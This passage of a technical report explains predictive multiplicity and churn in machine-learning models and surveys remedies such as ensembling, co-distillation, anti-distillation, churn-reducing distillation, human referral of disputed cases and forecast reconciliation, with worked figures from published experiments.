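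*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring performance on an individual by how much similarly accurate models disagree about that person. The conflict ratio is the share of models that give the less common answer. If 70 of 100 models would approve an applicant and 30 would not, the ratio is 0.3. The maximum is 0.5. Providers would give organisations using their systems a tool to calculate the ratio for each new person, so that staff could decide whether to rely on the prediction.

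This is an interpretation of the law, and Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that it goes beyond what the Act currently requires of organisations that use such systems. Courts have not yet ruled on these provisions. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

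The ratio also depends heavily on how the provider produces the models. In experiments with employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues found the least conflict when they varied only the settings and seeds, and more when they also resampled the training data. A provider who changed only the seed could therefore report too little conflict. The limit on accuracy also affects the ratio. The researchers included models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one, which was 77.6% accurate, so some of the conflict may come from models that nobody would deploy.

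A prediction with a low conflict ratio can still be wrong, since all the models may make the same mistake. This may happen when the training data contain few people from some group. Providers would still need to compare predictions with actual outcomes for each group.

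## How can prediction differences be reduced?

Developers can make runs agree more closely by averaging several models, training models together or tying a new model to the old one. Averaging four independent runs, for example, halves the typical gap between predictions, at about four times the cost. Greater agreement does not make the predictions right, so other methods use the remaining disagreement to decide which cases a person should check or which model to choose. (Smoother activations such as SmeLU and, for convex problems, smaller training steps also help, as earlier sections described.)

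### Repeating a run exactly

The most direct remedy is to remove all randomness from training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this with a 32-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. Two runs disagreed on about 8% of test images when nothing was fixed. When the starting weights, batches and augmentation were the same, runs on CPUs produced identical weights and predictions. Runs on GPUs still disagreed on 3.7% of images, because rounding made their weights differ within 100 steps. Software settings can also remove this rounding variation, but they slow training.

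Repeating a training run exactly is useful for finding bugs, and it lets an auditor recreate the model behind a disputed decision. But it only reproduces the model from one arbitrary seed, and another seed would still give different predictions. It also stops working as soon as anything changes. When Summers and Dinneen changed the last digit of one weight and kept everything else identical, more than 10% of predictions changed, so a developer who adds one patient record or updates the software should expect a similar effect.

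### Averaging several runs

Suppose two teams each train $k$ models with the same procedure and average their predictions. For one input, let the first team's predictions be $f_1,\dots,f_k$ and the second team's $g_1,\dots,g_k$. The gap between the two averages is

$$\bar f-\bar g=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i-g_i).$$

Squaring the sum gives $k$ squared terms and many cross terms. Each difference $f_i-g_i$ has an expected value of zero, because both models come from the same procedure. The differences are also independent of each other, so the cross terms average to zero. If $D$ is the expected squared difference between two single runs, then

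$$\mathbb E\big[(\bar f-\bar g)^2\big]=\frac{1}{k^2}\cdot kD=\frac Dk.$$

The typical size of the gap therefore shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt k$. The derivation requires no labels or assumptions about the inputs, so the result also holds for subgroups and shifted data.

Three experiments on advertising data can be used to check the $\sqrt k$ reduction, where $k$ is the number of networks averaged. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, averaged two networks trained on the public Criteo records. Shamir and Coviello (2020), in *Anti-Distillation*, averaged three trained on hundreds of billions of private records. *On the Factory Floor* reports the effect of averaging three networks in Google's search advertising. The fourth column divides the single-network figure by $\sqrt k$.

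| Data | Gap, single networks | Networks averaged | Expected gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.029 | 2 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Private advertising records | 11.25% | 3 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Google search advertising | 17% | 3 | 9.8% | 12% |

The Criteo row gives absolute gaps in click probability, and the other rows give relative gaps. The averages in Google's search system agreed less than averages of independent runs should, possibly because the networks were not fully independent. Large systems sometimes share parts between networks to save money.

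Averaging $k$ models takes $k$ times as much computing for training and for every prediction. If the total amount of computing is fixed, each network has to be smaller, and Google's engineers found that such an ensemble was less accurate than a single network using the same total computing. They also mention the burden of maintaining several models in a system with many parts.

Distillation avoids the need to run several models for each prediction by training a single "student" model to imitate their average. When Kim and colleagues distilled eight language models into one of 300 million parameters, the student kept 83% of the improvement in loss. This lower loss does not show that two such students would agree, since training a student adds randomness. Experiments on image classifiers provide some evidence that they would agree more often. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that distilling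 an average of two networks lowered churn between repeated runs of the whole process from 26.8% to 18.9% on CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 categories.

An ensemble can also be consistently wrong. Suppose 70% of runs recognise birds by their background and 30% by their shape. On a photograph of a bird in a street, a single run has a 30% chance of being right. A majority vote of 101 runs is almost certain to be wrong, and so is a vote of another 101 runs. Voting also preserves errors that most runs make about a small group of people.

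### How many models to combine

Eaton and colleagues suggest a practical rule: keep doubling the number of combined models, measure the loss on held-out data each time, and stop when it no longer falls much. Their upper bound on the disagreement between stacks becomes an exact formula for plain averages. Averaging two averages of $k$ models gives an average of $2k$ models, so the midpoint identity becomes

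$$D_k=4\,(R_k-R_{2k}),$$

where $D_k$ is the expected squared difference between two averages of $k$ models and $R_k$ is their expected squared loss. Suppose a single model has a loss of 0.200, and averaging ever more models would bring it down to 0.160:

| Models averaged | Loss | Drop in loss after doubling | $D_k$ | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2000 | 0.0200 | 0.080 | 28 points |
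| 2 | 0.1800 | 0.0100 | 0.040 | 20 points |
| 4 | 0.1700 | 0.0050 | 0.020 | 14 points |
| 8 | 0.1650 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 10 points |

A developer might well stop at eight models, because doubling the number would lower the loss by only 0.0025. But two averages of eight models would typically differ by 10 percentage points. Reducing that difference to 5 points takes 32 models, at which point doubling the number would lower the loss by about 0.0006. A rule to add models until the loss "stops falling" therefore needs a numerical limit on the drop, based on how much disagreement is acceptable.

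Such small drops are hard to measure without a very large labelled test set. A developer who has trained $2k$ models can instead split them into two groups of $k$ and compare the predictions of the two averages, which requires no labels.

### Training models to agree

Co-distillation trains two or more copies of a network at the same time and penalises them for making different predictions. In the version by Anil and colleagues, the copies first train separately for a while. Each of the $n$ copies then minimises

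$$\ell(f_i,y)+\psi\Big(f_i,\;\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}f_j\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $\psi$ measures how far the copy's prediction is from the average of the others. At the end, the developer keeps any one of them.

On the Criteo data, the average gap between the predictions of two retrained models fell from 0.029 to 0.019, slightly below the 0.022 for an average of two networks. The loss also fell a little. Making a prediction takes no more computation than before because only one copy is used, but all the copies must be trained. Computing the other copies' predictions can also add almost 50% to the computation needed to train each one. Training still works when these predictions are dozens of steps out of date, so groups of machines can train the copies without constant communication.

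Bhojanapalli and colleagues changed the penalty to a KL divergence taken in both directions and added a penalty on entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many labels. A classifier's lead is the gap in probability between its top two labels. Two classifiers can choose different labels only if the difference between their probabilities, summed over all labels, is more than the smaller of their leads. Churn should therefore fall if training makes the probabilities more similar or the leads larger, and penalising entropy enlarges the leads. The table shows accuracy and churn between independent repetitions.

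| Method | Training cost | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 churn | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 73.3% | 26.8% | 76.0% | 15.2% |
| Entropy penalty | 1× | 73.2% | 26.6% | 76.4% | 14.9% |
| Distilled average of two | 3× | 76.3% | 18.9% | 75.8% | 12.9% |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 76.6% | 17.7% | 76.7% | 11.5% |
| Co-distillation and entropy penalty | 2× | 76.5% | 17.1% | 76.6% | 11.1% |

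Co-distillation accounted for most of the reduction in churn. Fewer errors explain only part of its effect, because churn on CIFAR-100 also fell relative to the error rate, from 100% of it to 76%. The entropy penalty alone barely helped, and the researchers reported each method at its best setting, which makes small gains look larger. The penalty also made the predicted probabilities less reliable. On ImageNet, it raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.7 to 6.2 percentage points, whereas co-distillation reduced the gap to 2.4.

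Accuracy rose in these experiments, but Snapp and Shamir warn that forcing models to agree can lower it. Shamir and Coviello explain that training leads the copies to a compromise between the solutions each would have reached if trained alone. Making each copy larger can compensate for the lost accuracy, but it requires more computation.

### Training models to differ

Shamir and Coviello take the opposite approach, which they call anti-distillation. They keep the whole ensemble and penalise correlation between its members' predictions. During training, the method computes the correlation between each pair of members over a batch of examples and adds the squares of these correlations to the loss. If two members err in opposite directions, their errors cancel in the average, so the average varies less from run to run than it would with independent members.

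For ensembles of two networks classifying handwritten digits, the average difference in predicted probabilities between ensembles fell from 0.078 to 0.004, while accuracy stayed at 99.2%. The share of digits that two ensembles labelled differently fell much less, from 0.64% to 0.37%.

On the private advertising data, a mild penalty lowered the relative PD of a three-network ensemble from 6.5% to 4.7%, but raised its logarithmic loss by 0.38%. A single network's loss was 0.22% higher than the ordinary ensemble's, so the penalty raised the loss by more than averaging had lowered it. The ensemble still ranked advertisements better than the single network did. A penalty ten times as strong lowered PD to 2.9% and raised the loss by 4.7%.

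The method is expected to reduce accuracy somewhat. Accurate click models must be correlated, because they all give high scores to the advertisements people click on, and a strong penalty reduces that correlation. Good tuning can keep the loss small. In Google's search system, the method lowered PD from 12% to 10% with no loss of accuracy.

### Keeping a new model close to the old one

Companies often care more about how predictions change when a new version replaces the old one than about differences between two runs of the same procedure. In this setting, churn is the share of cases whose predicted label changes. Some churn is necessary because a better model has to correct mistakes, but the rest disrupts users and makes the improvement harder to verify. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues calculate how many changed cases must be labelled to confirm the improvement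 in the earlier example, where accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. Labelling 10 is enough if churn is at its minimum of 1%, but it takes almost 1,000 at the maximum of 19%.

One way to reduce churn is to train the new model partly on the old model's predictions. If the old model got a training example right, the target is a mixture of its prediction and the true label. If it got the example wrong, the target is the true label alone, and the example usually gets less weight.

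Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, found that using the mixture everywhere works better. With $g(x)$ as the old prediction and $y$ as the label, the new model's target is

$$\lambda y+(1-\lambda)\,g(x).$$

The best possible new model then predicts $\lambda p(x)+(1-\lambda)g(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the true probability and $g(x)$ is the old model's prediction. For example, if the true probability is 0.8, the old model predicted 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the new model predicts 0.7. If churn is measured by the difference in probabilities, then for a suitable $\lambda$ this is provably also the most accurate model that stays within a given limit on churn.

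Ignoring the old model where it seems wrong can do harm, because even a good forecast often disagrees with a single outcome. Suppose the true probability of yes is 0.6 and the old model predicts exactly that. If the old prediction gets full weight whenever it agrees with the label, the target is 0.6 in the 60% of cases labeled yes and 0 in the 40% labeled no. The average target is then 0.36, so the new model would switch from yes, the correct decision, to no. Mixing the old prediction with the label in every case keeps the average target at 0.6 for any $\lambda$.

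To test the methods, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 examples, added 1,000 more, then trained a successor. They repeated this 100 times. For each method, they chose the setting with the least churn among those at least as accurate as retraining from scratch. On CIFAR-10, churn was 52% when they retrained from scratch, 48% when they started from the old weights, 46% with the method of Cormier and colleagues, and 29% with distillation. On census income data, distillation lowered churn from 6.3% to 4.4%.

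The CIFAR-10 models had seen very few images and made many errors, so they had unusual room to improve. On a set of brain recordings, distillation cut churn from 48% to 2%. A new model that differs from the old one on 2% of answers can be at most 2 percentage points more accurate, so distillation mostly preserved the old model, and the new data barely improved it.

Tying each version to the last also preserves old mistakes. Google's engineers make this objection to starting from the old weights, and add that a new, more reproducible kind of model has no earlier version to start from. Record-keeping also becomes harder because, as Anil and colleagues point out, recreating a distilled model requires its teacher, the teacher's own teacher and everything used to train them.

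### Passing conflicts to a person

A hospital can also use disagreement as a warning by running two models and sending the cases on which they conflict to a doctor. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report churn separately for images that a model labels correctly and incorrectly, so their figures show what this would achieve for ordinary image classifiers.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of one model | 6.0% | 24.0% |
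| Second run disagrees when the first is right | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Second run disagrees when the first is wrong | 54% | 45% |
| Images sent to a person | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| Error rate on the remaining images | 3.0% | 15.6% |

The last row is calculated from the other rows. On ImageNet, disagreement between the two runs fails to flag 55% of the errors. These errors make up 13.3% of all images, or 15.6% of the images not flagged. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of error, but it misses every case where both runs make the same mistake.

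Banerjee and colleagues combine two signals: how clearly an ensemble favours one answer, and how much each member's prediction changes when they slightly alter the internal representation of the input. They send cases with a low combined score to an expert. In experiments with fine-tuned language models, ensembles let far fewer errors pass unchecked than a single model did, but sent moderately more cases for review. The calculation assumes that the expert is always right. If models conflict more often about a small group, its members are also referred more often and wait longer for a decision.

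### Reconciling two models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) that substantial disagreement need not persist, because two people whose models disagree can use data they both accept to improve at least one of the models. Suppose model A's estimates of disease risk are much higher than model B's for 100 held-out patients, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.40, and 45 of the patients turn out to have the disease. Model A's estimates are too high by 0.25 on average, so the two people subtract 0.25 from its estimate for each patient it rates much higher than B does. Its mean squared error on the group falls by 0.25², or 0.0625.

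The next step is to find another group on which the models' average predictions differ. The actual rate cannot equal both averages, so at least one model is off by at least half the gap, and correcting it lowers its error by at least the square of that amount. Since error cannot fall below zero, the process must end. The two models then nearly agree on almost all cases, and both are more accurate than at the start.

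This is a strong reply to the claim that equally accurate models can conflict with no way to choose between them, but it depends on having enough data. With 50 patients in the group, the measured disease rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to show reliably which model is off by 10 points. The process also does not reveal any one patient's true probability, which Roth and colleagues regard as unknowable. It cannot correct a mistake that both models share, and two nearly equal probabilities can still fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

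Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, apply the idea to many models. They repeatedly take the pairs that disagree most, find which model in each pair does worse on the disputed held-out cases, and move its predictions towards both the labels and the group's average. They apply the same correction to new cases on which the pair disagrees in the same direction. This often brought disagreement close to zero while keeping accuracy competitive.

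An additional step, local patching, addresses shared mistakes. If a model's predictions are mostly too high or mostly too low for similar held-out cases, this step shifts its prediction, but only if the shift does not increase the squared error among those cases. This check is essential because a correct forecast of a 10% disease risk is too high for the nine people in ten who turn out not to have the disease. Lowering the forecast to zero would raise the squared error from 0.09 to 0.10, so the procedure rejects the change.

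The third technique, outlier correction, is riskier. It changes labels that differ greatly from the models' average prediction, on the assumption that they are errors or flukes. If the models are consistently wrong about a small group, the technique may replace that group's true outcomes with the models' errors. Changing held-out labels also makes them less reliable for evaluating later corrections. A developer would need the original labels, broken down by group, to notice wrongly changed labels.

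### Choosing a model with extra tests

When several models are equally good on ordinary data, a developer can pick the one that does best on a stress test. Variation between training runs limits the gain. The 50 ImageNet classifiers trained by D'Amour and colleagues averaged 19.7% accuracy on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of 50 would reach about 25%, which is still poor. Doing well on one stress test is also a weak predictor of doing well on another.

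In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues widen the choice by training several models that are meant to differ. For each training image, they compute every model's input gradient, which describes how its output responds to small changes in each pixel. They then penalise the squared cosine of the angle between two models' gradients:

$$\cos^2\!\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\nabla_x f_2(x)\big).$$

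The penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular, as they can be when one model responds to the bird's shape and another to the background.

Models could also satisfy this condition by giving the same answers on all real images and differing only on pixel patterns that never occur in photographs. Another penalty therefore keeps the gradients close to the directions in which natural images vary. Learning these directions requires unlabelled images, ideally including some like those the model will process in use.

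The resulting models gave the same answers on most familiar images while relying on different features. Some did better on shifted data than ordinarily trained models, and distilling selected features produced a single, more robust model. But someone has to select those features, using examples from the new setting or knowledge of the task. Shape is the right feature for birds, for example, but colour may be better for traffic signs.

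Developers can also use their knowledge of rare cases in training. *On the Factory Floor* describes two click models that make the same predictions for the advertisements usually shown. One attributes high click rates to a good position on the page and the other to relevance, so they differ on relevant advertisements in low positions. Google's engineers required predictions to match actual click rates, on average, for such rare cases. The difference between two models in how many advertisements they would show fell by 85%, while the loss rose by 0.03%. The engineers could then halve the number of networks in the ensemble and keep the same consistency in the live system. The method requires developers to know which rare cases matter and to have data on them.
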